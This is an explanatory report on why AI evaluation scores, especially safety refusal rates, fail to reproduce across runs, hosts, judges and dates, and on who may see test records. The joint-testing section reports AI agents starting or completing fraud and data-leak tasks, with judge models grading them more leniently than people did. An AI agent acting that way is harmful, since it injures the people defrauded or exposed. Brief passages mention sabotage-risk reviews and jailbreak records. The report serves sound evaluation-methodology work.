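A small p-value doesn't show what caused the gap. The judge may have become stricter while the model stayed the same, or the judge's own verdicts may have varied, as they did in Suzuki's tests. The outsider can check this by having one judge grade the old and new answers together. If the gap disappears, it came from the grading.

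### Repeated runs and the size of the noise

McNemar's test assumes that the items change independently. That assumption fails if something affects a whole run, such as a change in how the provider's servers are set up that day. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on each day, but its verdict changed between the first day and the second on one prompt through one Google service and on two prompts through the other. A tester who repeats a run five times in one afternoon would miss this variation, so it's better to spread the repeats over several days.

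Repeated runs also measure the noise directly. Suppose the developer had run the test twice in October and 20 verdicts had changed between those runs. The totals of two runs would then typically differ by about √20, or 4.5 answers, through chance alone. The outsider's gap of 15 would be more than three times as large, which would be stronger evidence of a real change than the 35 changed verdicts give on their own.

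With several runs before and after, the outsider can see which requests the model answers differently. One safe answer followed by one unsafe answer could easily be chance, but five safe answers followed by five unsafe ones are hard to explain that way. Even if the model answers a request safely only half the time, that sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The AAIMES Network recommends running several trials per item and reporting the uncertainty with the score. The developer needs to do this too, because an outsider can't go back and collect more answers from October.

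### When the difference is not significant

Suppose the re-run had given 472 safe answers instead of 465. If we treat the runs as separate samples, z is 1.2 and p is 0.24, and the 95% interval for the change in the share of safe answers runs from a rise of about 1 percentage point to a fall of about 4. The test had too few requests to rule out a fall of 4 points, which would mean that unsafe answers had doubled from 4% to 8%. Many testers would still report that they had confirmed the developer's result.

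Statistical significance is harder to reach when failures are rare. If the answers to five requests changed from safe to unsafe and none changed the other way, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.06. With five or fewer changed answers, the test can never reach the usual 0.05 threshold. But if the five unsafe answers contained working instructions for a weapon, the outsider should report them whatever the p-value.

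In Suzuki's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on four prompts through Anthropic's API and on none through Amazon Bedrock. An exact McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.125, so the difference in verdicts was not significant. But the full text of the answers varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic and on two through Amazon, with a p-value below one in a million. The two services were clearly behaving differently, but the verdicts were too coarse to show it.

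To claim agreement, the outsider has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. If the margin is 2 percentage points and the runs are treated as separate samples, 500 requests are too few. Even if both runs total exactly 480, the interval extends 2.4 points either side of zero. Item records or repeated runs can narrow it.

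### Old HELM records and new local runs

The largest item-by-item comparison in the Every Eval Ever project shows that failed matches often have nothing to do with chance. Batzner and colleagues ran three open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the scores with HELM's official records. They could match the items in 39 of the 42 comparisons.

The other three were all on Entity-Matching, the product-matching test on which none of the item hashes had matched. HELM's own item numbers did not show the mismatch, because all 1,000 appeared in both files. Anyone who matched the files by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions and could have mistaken the result for a change in the model. Batzner and colleagues got the official questions again when they went back to the older version of the data-processing software.

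The largest disagreement among the matched items came from a reasoning test on which the official run recorded empty answers for Pythia. More detailed official logs showed that the model had produced text. Each answer began with a line break, which the test's settings defined as the signal to stop, so the software cut the answer down to nothing before scoring it. The official run apparently used the host Together AI, while the new one ran locally. Both used temperature zero, and repeating the official run any number of times would not have made its zeros a fair measure of the model.

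On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed on 92.2% of matched items for Pythia, 92.0% for Vicuna and 92.7% for Falcon. This test uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If an item has a probability p of being scored correct in any one run, two independent runs agree on it with a probability of

p² + (1 − p)²

because they can both be right or both be wrong. If p is 0.96 for every item, the runs agree on 92.3% of them. The same is true if p is 0.04. When some items are easier than others, agreement is higher than the formula gives for the average p, because the model nearly always gets the easy items right and the hard ones wrong.

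Chance could therefore explain the WikiFact results, but the comparison doesn't prove that it does. The official files stored one answer per question and the local files stored five, so the official and local procedures were not quite the same. The formula also requires the true p for each item, which we can't learn from one run. A second local run would have shown directly how often two runs of the same set-up agree.

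Several smaller differences remain unexplained. The questions matched, the answers were not empty and the settings did not call for random sampling, but some answers still changed, mostly Pythia's. Batzner and colleagues suspect the serving software, but they could not separate its effect from that of a different weights file, numerical precision or tokenizer because the old records lacked the details.

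### Developers' scores and Epoch AI's own runs

Epoch AI has compared developers' published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It chose eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different company. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 69.8% in Meta's report and 67% in Epoch's run. For GPT-5, the figures were 85.7% and 84.5%.

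Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. Its results make large exaggerations on this benchmark unlikely but do not rule out smaller ones. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 percentage points, so a company could have overstated its score by 4 points or more without the test detecting it. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven companies that reported their own scores, six reported higher scores than Epoch found. Across all seven, the reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. With only seven companies, this pattern could easily arise by chance.

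A paired comparison, question by question, would have been more sensitive. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and randomly drawing that many from a larger pool would alone give a standard error of about 2.6 points for a model that scores 84.5%. Most of Epoch's margin probably comes from this sampling of questions, which affects Epoch's score and the company's equally when both use the same questions. Epoch could have removed most of that margin with the companies' item-level answers.

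The check also covers a case that leaves the two sides little to disagree about, because the questions are public and each has one correct answer. The check gives no direct evidence about refusal rates, which often depend on private requests and on how a judge reads each answer.

### Joint tests by government institutes

In 2024, the AAIMES Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began testing whether its members could get the same results. In its first joint exercise, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 5 percentage points, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

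The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and in how long the model could write. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. The network calls these results aligned, but its published margins for the US and UK scores (0.5 and 0.6 points) don't overlap, so some real difference may remain.

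On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the US team recorded a score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The US team had spent more time improving its prompt and had asked the model to reason first, so the teams had tested the same model under different conditions, and none had made a mistake. A developer and an outsider could both accurately report different refusal rates for the same reason.

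The network now advises testers to compare early results with developers' scores and to investigate substantial gaps. The GSM8K case shows the value of this, but a tester who looks for bugs only when the scores disagree will tend to correct results towards the developer's figure, and will overlook a bug that happens to produce a match. Reading some transcripts from runs whose scores match the developer's would reduce this bias.

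The institutes' third joint test later measured chance variation in agents. In its cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two unnamed open models with shared baseline settings and ten attempts per task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in the Intercode benchmark on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. On about half the tasks, a tester who made only one attempt could easily have recorded a capable model as unable to do the task. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

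The published accounts of this exercise differ on one result. In the full report, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F was largely unaffected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary, swaps the two models. The full report breaks the scores down by temperature, so the mistake is probably in the summary.

The network's direct evidence on safety results comes from two multilingual exercises. In the second joint test, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Singapore ran safety tests in ten languages, and each institute had people check the answers and the judge model's verdicts in its own languages. The third test took a similar approach with agents in nine languages, using tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information.

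UK AISI reports that in the third test, two judge models disagreed with the human graders in an average of about 23% and 28% of cases. The rate varied by language, from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. The judges were usually more lenient than people. In some cases, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification. The human graders failed the agent because it had partly complied, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. Disagreements of this size could easily outweigh the 3-point gap in the invented example. More runs would not remove them, because the graders applied different standards to the same behaviour.

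Seah and colleagues also noticed that agents sometimes complied with one harmful task and refused a similar one, with no clear reason in the wording. They suggest that randomness could be the cause. Repeating each task several times would test this. If an agent refuses one task five times out of five and completes the other every time, it is probably responding to a difference between the tasks.

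Singapore ran the main tests in both multilingual exercises. The other institutes graded the answers Singapore collected, and France and Korea ran variations with different settings in the third exercise. The exercises therefore provide good evidence of how far graders agree about the same answers, but little evidence of whether a second institute, given the same instructions, would have measured the same safety rate.

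## Re-running at another host or at a later date

An outsider may have to re-run a test at another host or months later, and either difference can change the score by more than chance would. The new host may cut answers short or add its own filter. After a few months, the provider may have withdrawn the model, or the judge may no longer exist.

### Open models at different hosts

Epoch AI measured how much the choice of host affects scores by sending the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond to several open models and changing only the host. The models included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Epoch ran each combination of model and host four times and averaged the scores. When a request failed, the software retried it up to three times and marked the answer wrong if every retry failed.

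Every model's score differed between providers, some more than others. Small gaps mean little because, with four runs, chance alone could separate two equally good providers by up to about 4 points if both score around 80%. The faults Epoch found are easier to interpret than the score differences.

| Fault | Where Epoch saw it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Several hosts, mainly for GLM-4.6 through the gateway OpenRouter | Unanswered questions count as wrong |
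| Empty or cut-off answers, with room to spare | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter | The final answer is missing |
| A lower output limit than advertised | SiliconFlow and Cerebras, among others | Long reasoning stops before the answer |
| A lost reasoning setting | gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter | Low, medium and high reasoning perform alike |

The fault on Bedrock would be the hardest to notice because the requests succeeded. A tester's record would list "high" reasoning, but OpenRouter had not passed the right setting to Bedrock. A tester who used only one reasoning level would have had no other results to compare. Testers therefore need to record the gateway as well as the host.

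Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers only when comparing hosts. It normally resolves all errors before reporting its public benchmark scores. If someone copied the host scores into a ledger without noting how failed requests were counted, a host's rate limit would look like a weakness of the model.

Hosts served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch notes that new models often arrive with serving bugs that companies fix over time. This is awkward for safety testers, who want results as soon as a model comes out.

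*Token Arena* (2026) covers 19 endpoints that serve gpt-oss-120b, and its results table lists scores from 41.5 to 51.0 on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. That gap of 9.5 points is about three problems. The table's caption links the gap to faster versions that run at lower precision, but puts it at 12.5 points, so the exact size is uncertain.

Even one company can offer the same model through interfaces that give different results. Epoch cites a report from the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one modelled on OpenAI's. An outsider who chose the standard interface for convenience could get a score far below the developer's.

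### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, built a test for hosts, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, after users complained about how Kimi K2 handled tools. The test compares each host's responses to 4,000 requests with those of Moonshot's own API. For each request, the model can reply in text or call a tool (ask a piece of software to do something).

The main measure shows whether the host's model calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's API also made. Recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. The F1 score combines them:

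F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In one test, Kimi K2 called a tool on 1,325 requests when run on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and on 1,274 when run through Moonshot's API. The published figures imply that both called a tool on the same 1,086 requests. With Moonshot's API as the reference, vLLM's precision was 82.0%, its recall 85.2% and its F1 83.6%.

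Even the right model can't reach an F1 of 100%, because its answers vary from run to run. When Moonshot compared repeated runs of its own API, F1 averaged 84% for this version of Kimi K2, and the lowest score was 82.7%. Moonshot therefore accepts any host that scores above 80%.

The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls whose contents fit the format the tool requires. The table shows some results from November 15, 2025, for version K2 0905. Moonshot gave exact F1 scores only for hosts that missed the threshold.

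| Provider | F1 | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |

Ten of the 12 outside hosts passed on F1, but at four of those ten, more than a quarter of the tool calls were invalid. Groq's calls were all valid, but it often made them on different requests than Moonshot did. For the newer Kimi K2 Thinking, nine of 11 hosts passed a threshold of 73%. Chutes, one of the two that failed, called tools on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while Moonshot called them on 1,958.

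Invalid tool calls can distort a safety test of agents. Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of harmful tasks when all its calls are valid, and each task takes five calls. If only 72% of calls are valid at another host, and one invalid call ends the attempt, the model would complete about 8% of the tasks there (0.40 × 0.72⁵). A tester could mistake the effect of the host's poor engineering for safe behavior by the model.

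vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such failure to its causes. In an engineer's first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, the model made only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The main fault was in the template that turns a conversation into a single text. vLLM had silently dropped an option it did not recognise, so the text lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. The model carried on the conversation as plain text and rarely called a tool. Two smaller faults garbled some prompts and discarded some good calls.

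After Moonshot corrected the template, without changing the weights, valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 calls were still invalid. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks calls to any tool not listed in the current request. It also cleans up the labels of earlier tool calls before they reach the model.

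The verifier measures how closely a host matches Moonshot's whole service, so a host that runs the published weights faithfully could still score worse because it lacks the Enforcer. For a safety tester, neither service is the "true" model. A result from Moonshot's API applies to the weights plus Moonshot's extra software, and a company that runs the weights alone may see different behaviour.

Moonshot AI has since widened the test to six checks, listed in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which it published with the Kimi K2.6 model. The first tests whether a host applies settings such as temperature correctly, and the host must pass it before the others begin. The rest cover reading text in images, answering questions about images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. The long answers can expose memory faults and losses from rounding that short tests miss. A full round takes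 about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

None of the six checks measures refusals, so a host could pass them all and still add a system prompt or filter that changes a safety score. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades. It has published half of the 4,000 requests along with its own responses, so others can check the grading, but a host can also use them to tune its service to the test.

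### Host filters, precision and retirement dates

Hosts of closed models differ too. *Silent Updates* reports that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's GPT-5 models and that OpenAI's own API does not. A tester who used Azure would have measured the model and Microsoft's filter together.

A host's default filter can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model with no filter complies with 50 of 500 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 90%. At a host whose filter blocks 140 of the requests, including 40 of those 50, the model complies with only 10. If blocked requests count as refusals, the refusal rate at that host is 98%.

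Leaving out the blocked requests does not solve the problem. The model received 360 requests and declined 350, or 97.2%, because the filter had removed most of the requests it would have failed to decline. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that a rejection outside the model is not direct evidence of what the model can do. A tester can separate the model from the filter by running the same requests through a service without the filter, if one exists, and publishing both rates.

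The effect of numerical precision is harder to isolate because most hosts don't disclose it. Of the seven hosts in *Silent Updates*, only Together AI published the precision of individual models. It listed a 4-bit format for gpt-oss-120b, while Groq served the same model without disclosing a format. If the model refused at different rates on the two hosts, a tester could not tell whether precision was the reason. Context windows can also differ between hosts, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), so a long agent test that fits at one host might fail at another.

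The choice of host also affects how long a re-run remains possible. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed the model until September 10, 143 days later. A version of Cohere's Command R lasted about eleven months longer on Bedrock than on Cohere's API. An outsider could still have tested the models on Bedrock during those extra months, but any difference from an old score could have come from the change of host as well as the later date. Testing each model on both services while both offered it would have shown how much the host mattered.

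### A ranking that nobody can re-run

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, describes what happened to a small study within about ten weeks. It had asked eight open models, all served by one commercial provider, to read a prompt and list the rules and conditions in it. Each model received the same request two to five times, and Sarkar compared the lists with a measure called the Jaccard index:

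Jaccard = number of items in both lists ÷ number of items in either list

If two runs each list eight rules and share six, there are ten different rules and the index is 0.6. The models' averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, and Sarkar ranked them from most to least consistent. The task is unrelated to safety, but many safety comparisons take the same form, with a few dozen prompts, an average for each model and a ranked table.

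Sarkar made the measurements between May 30 and June 11, 2026, and queried the provider again on August 17. The provider had retired four of the eight models on July 15, including the two at the top of the table. Of the 15 models that Sarkar had measured, tried without success or considered as substitutes, ten were no longer available. Anyone with enough computing power could still run the open weights, but that would test a different service from the one in the study.

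The loss matters because the order of the top two models was uncertain. The leading model's score was based on only three prompts, and the runner-up's on 22. When Sarkar redrew the prompts at random many times, the bottom model stayed last in 99% of the draws, but the top two each kept their places in only 68%. More tests might have settled their order, but the provider no longer serves either model.

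Some of the results also depended on how Sarkar had combined the study's rounds, because some prompts had gone to the same model in more than one round. One reasonable rule keeps the result from the round with the larger budget. Another keeps the earliest result and uses later rounds only to fill gaps. Switching from the first rule to the second changed the scores of four of the eight models and the ranks of three. It also lowered the share of cases in which a model returned the same items every time from 27.6% to 20.5%. For gpt-oss-20b, the number of such cases fell from four to zero.

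Sarkar had originally applied the second rule without recording it. The first comparison of the rules was wrong because it replaced only one of the table's eight rows and implied that the other seven would stay the same. People who keep a safety ledger face this choice whenever a developer repeats part of a test, so the record should state the rule and keep the results it excludes.

The audit also led Sarkar to withdraw a finding. An earlier version of the study had described models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as "structurally inaccessible", partly because 27 requests to one DeepSeek model had all failed. Sarkar's own software timed out any request after 60 seconds and logged it as a connection failure, but models that reason at length before answering can easily take longer.

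Sarkar could not confirm this explanation because the provider had retired the models involved, but a trial with 11 current models showed that it was plausible. One needed 77.7 seconds to answer, so the old software would have recorded it as unavailable. Eight of the 11 failed when Sarkar limited them to 1,500 tokens and succeeded with 8,000, although the original study had set no such limit. In a refusal test, a time limit or a token limit like these could make a slow or verbose model appear never to give a harmful answer.

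Sarkar examined seven claims and assumptions, and only the claim that gpt-oss-120b was the least consistent model held up well. Most of the checking was possible because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs. The study covers one provider and an unusual task, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. But these mistakes were all ordinary choices about software and analysis, and a reader who saw only the ranked table would not have found them.

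### Published studies and long-term tracking

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat software-engineering research from two leading 2024 conferences. They reviewed 85 articles that used language models, 69 of which used OpenAI's. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of the 18 could be run. The researchers repeated each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the published values fell in the range that covered 95% of the new results.

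| Task | Published values that fell within the range |
|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | None of the 2 |
| Summarising code | None that the researchers could test |
| Writing search patterns for text | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws | About two thirds |
| Parsing computer logs | 25 of 32 |

The code translation study had the largest gap. It reported a success rate of 79.9% for translations from Python, while the re-runs gave between 45.6% and 55.3%. The original article did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either could explain the gap, and so could a mistake in the original study.

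A match with the published result can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In the study of security flaws, one measure varied from 50% to 82% across the re-runs, so a wide range of published values would have counted as reproduced.

Most of the obstacles were familiar, such as missing scripts and unspecified versions of software libraries. Angermeir and colleagues found only one obstacle specific to commercial models, which was that the provider had retired them. This affected at least four of the 18 studies, and no change to the code could fix it. An official badge for reusable research files was little help, because half the articles with the badge had files that were incomplete, broken or poorly documented a year later.

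Repeating a test on a model over time gives more detail than a single re-run. For *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti gave four GPT models the same task at intervals over 18 months. The models had to predict a material's bandgap, a property that affects how well it conducts electricity. The table shows each model's average error and the largest deviation from that average in any one session.

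| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest departure from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| A fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change at OpenAI on November 20, 2024. OpenAI released a new GPT-4o snapshot with that date, so the jump may come from a switch to a different version rather than a change within one version. The smaller figures are hard to interpret because they combine chance with real change, and the largest departure tends to grow as sessions are added.

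Changes in judge models can also prevent a re-run from reproducing the original scores. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to reproduce three benchmarks for mental health support chatbots. They could not fully reproduce one, MentalChat16K, because companies had retired its judge models. Newer judges from the same families gave consistently lower scores to identical answers. Empathy and active listening scores fell most, while safety scores changed less.

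On another benchmark, most results changed by less than 0.05 even with newer judges such as GPT-5. Some sets of grading criteria evidently give more consistent results than others when the judge changes.

### Providers' own accounts of lost quality

A provider can also make a model worse by accident while its name and weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) acknowledges that three bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of high demand.

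InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2. The third, a fault in the software that prepares the model's code for Google's chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

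If the first bug misrouted requests at random, about 80 of 500 requests that a tester sent to Sonnet 4 in that worst hour would have gone to the wrong servers. The accounts do not show whether the bugs changed refusals. A careful ledger keeper would attach a warning to every run on the affected models in those weeks, which is possible only if the runs are dated, and would keep the warnings up to date. Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12, shortly before it announced that it had found the causes.

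The bugs were hard to recognise because Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chips. Each bug had different symptoms on different systems, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and more frequent quality checks.

A second episode, in 2026, affected a product but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the software around the model in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and two related products:

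- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model to keep its messages short, which made its coding worse. It removed the instruction on April 20.

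An outsider who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own evaluations also failed to reproduce the problems at first. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction about length, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Two unrelated experiments had also hidden the bug from Anthropic's staff. For a safety result to cover a product like Claude Code, testers need to run some evaluations in the public version of that product and record the version number.

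### Preparing for a later re-run

A tester can take steps during the first run to make later comparisons easier. The easiest is to timestamp every request as well as the run, since some of Anthropic's faults were much worse at some hours than at others. Venugopal and colleagues also recommend reporting the exact version name. Saving every raw answer is easy too, and allows regrading after the model is no longer available. Sarkar goes further and recommends treating the stored outputs as a study's main product and presenting any ranking as a dated document.

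Before each run, the tester can send a small panel of fixed items whose results should be predictable. Moonshot's first check works in this way, because a host that ignores the settings never reaches the main tests. A panel for safety evaluations could look like this:

| Item | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A problem that needs a very long answer | An output limit lower than advertised, or a short timeout |
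| The same problem at low and high reasoning | A lost reasoning setting |
| A request that requires a tool | A faulty template or tool format |
| Borderline harmful requests, sent several times | A new filter, system prompt or model |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | A filter that blocks too much |

The panel should stay the same across hosts and dates, and some of its items should stay private. If the long answer stops early, the tester can fix the problem or choose another host before paying for the full evaluation.

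Running an open-weight model as a control helps to show whether the tester's own setup has changed. Suppose the outsider who tests Model A also tests an open model on a local machine, keeping the weights, template, serving software, chip and random seed fixed. A year later, the outsider repeats both tests. If the open model gives the same answers but the judge now marks ten more of them as unsafe, the grading has changed. If the open model's answers and verdicts are unchanged, a clear drop in Model A's score more likely comes from a change its provider made.

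The control has to include the software as well as the weights. Kimi K2's valid tool calls rose from 218 to 1,007 with the same weights, so a tester who updated the template between two runs could mistake the repair for an improvement in the model.

When a provider announces that it will withdraw a model, a tester can run that model one last time, along with its replacement, on the same items in the same week, and have the same judge grade both. If the provider is retiring the judge, the old and new judges can both grade a set of stored answers while the old one still works. Later readers can then see how far the two judges differ and allow for that when comparing scores from before and after the change.

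## Who may see the records and who may repeat the tests

Stored answers and item lists help only people who are allowed to read them. The hypothetical developer's instance file holds 500 harmful requests and the 20 answers in which Model A complied. Publishing the file would let anyone check the 96% result, but it would also release the 20 harmful answers and the wording that produced them. The developer therefore has to decide who may read which parts. An outsider who would rather repeat the test needs the provider's consent.

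### Reasons for withholding records

The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote the AAIMES Network's guidance on what evaluators should share. The institute's default is openness, with exceptions for hazardous content, attack methods and test items that could leak into training data.

A test of whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon may need detailed questions with correct answers, and those answers are dangerous in themselves. For such tests, the institute suggests publishing how the evaluators built and validated the questions, with some metadata and perhaps a few synthetic examples. A full record of successful jailbreaks would show attackers how to repeat them, so the institute would send it only to parties such as the model's developer or a government institute.

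Leaked test items can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, and make its later scores misleading. Some testers put a unique code, called a "canary string", in their files to help detect contamination. The code doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it. Developers can also use published items to generate similar ones for training. The institute therefore thinks evaluators can reduce the risk substantially only by holding back a large share of the items.

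Privacy and trade secrets are further reasons to limit access. In 2024, NTIA, a US telecommunications policy agency, warned that outside access could compromise both. A safety test built from real conversations may contain names or medical details. A system prompt or an internal agent's transcript can show competitors how a company works. Anthropic gives similar reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it lists computing and training information as commercially sensitive.

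Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that outside testers also need to keep their held-out test sets private from developers. Ordinary API access makes this hard because the provider receives every test item the tester sends. Running the test inside sealed hardware could keep the items from the developer and the model's weights from the tester.

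These reasons mostly apply to prompts, answers and transcripts. They rarely justify leaving out the model snapshot, the date, the number of items, the judge's version or the number of errors. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak results, for example, could have given the number of requests without helping an attacker.

### Three audiences for one record

The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences and would give each a different level of detail. Applied to the invented test, its scheme could look like this:

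| Audience | What it could receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The rate and its interval, counts by category and outcome, all settings, the judge's version, how the testers wrote the requests, and a few harmless examples |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments, evaluation networks and oversight bodies | All 500 requests and answers, under agreed controls |
| The model's developer, if an outsider ran the test | The requests that produced harmful answers, so that it can fix the model |

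The scheme depends on who counts as trusted. The institute mentions parties with an established role in improving safety in the public interest. A government institute easily fits that description, but a university researcher who has criticised the developer may not, even though that researcher might check the record most sceptically.

The arrangement in the last row also has a drawback, because a developer that receives the 20 failed requests can train the model to decline exactly those, which brings back contamination. An outside tester can guard against this by reporting some of the failures in detail and keeping the rest for a later test.

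### Checking records that stay private

Several methods fall between publishing a file and locking it away. They differ in what an outsider can verify.

| Method | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted log with a public password | The arithmetic and the verdicts | That the answers are genuine |
| Log for approved readers only | The same, but only for approved readers | For everyone else, the approved readers' word |
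| Description with synthetic examples | Whether the design of the test suits the claim | The score |
| Held-out items | Whether a model does better on published items than on hidden ones | That the hidden items are comparable |
| Published hash of a private record | That a record shown later is the one that existed at the time | The contents, until someone sees them |

Encrypting a log and publishing the password guards against contamination, because automated programs that collect training data pick up only scrambled text, while a person can open the file in seconds. Epoch AI's CAPTCHA serves the same purpose. Neither method would stop someone looking for working jailbreaks, so hazardous records need a list of approved readers.

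Held-out requests serve as a control that can reveal whether a developer has trained on the published ones. Suppose the developer publishes 100 of its requests, chosen at random, and leaves the other 400 with an outside institute. A year later, Model A's successor declines 99 of the 100 public requests (99%) and 372 of the 400 private ones (93%). If the model were equally likely to decline requests from either group, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time, so the developer has probably trained on the public requests or similar ones. The random choice matters because publishing the easiest requests would produce the same gap without any such training.

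A published hash becomes much more useful when a trusted reader can check some of the records behind it. Suppose 25 of the 500 recorded verdicts are wrong. The developer publishes a hash of each record, and an institute then picks 50 records at random and reads them. The probability that its sample includes at least one wrong verdict is

1 − (450/500 × 449/499 × … × 426/476) = 0.93

The hashes prevent the developer from correcting those 50 records after learning which ones the institute has picked. The public sees none of the prompts but learns what an outsider found in a random tenth of the file. The check still depends on the institute's readers recognising wrong verdicts.

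An outside reviewer can do something similar for a whole document. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, along with other material. Its published review covers Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. A reader who trusts METR can then judge whether the redacted passages matter, but cannot check the evidence in them.

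### Terms of service and a legal safe harbour

An outsider who can't see the records may still want to re-run the test, but the provider's terms of service may forbid it. *Silent Updates* found that six of nine developers restrict benchmarking or use language that might restrict it.

Cohere's terms rule out using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which they could apply to benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall counted both kinds as restrictions. That is a cautious reading, because a university's refusal test is hardly a competing product, but a tester without a lawyer may not want to take the risk. The study also found that Together AI, a host, explicitly banned benchmarking.

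Providers enforce such clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under its competing-product clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic.

Safety testers face a further difficulty because hundreds of harmful requests from one account look much like misuse. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reviewed the policies and enforcement of seven AI companies. They note that a company can restrict testers' accounts, and that many companies block certain requests or limit what their models do in ways that hinder safety research.

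Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The researchers point to comparable protections in copyright, financial regulation and whistleblowing. Several people who commented on NTIA's work had already asked for protection from intellectual property claims and other liability.

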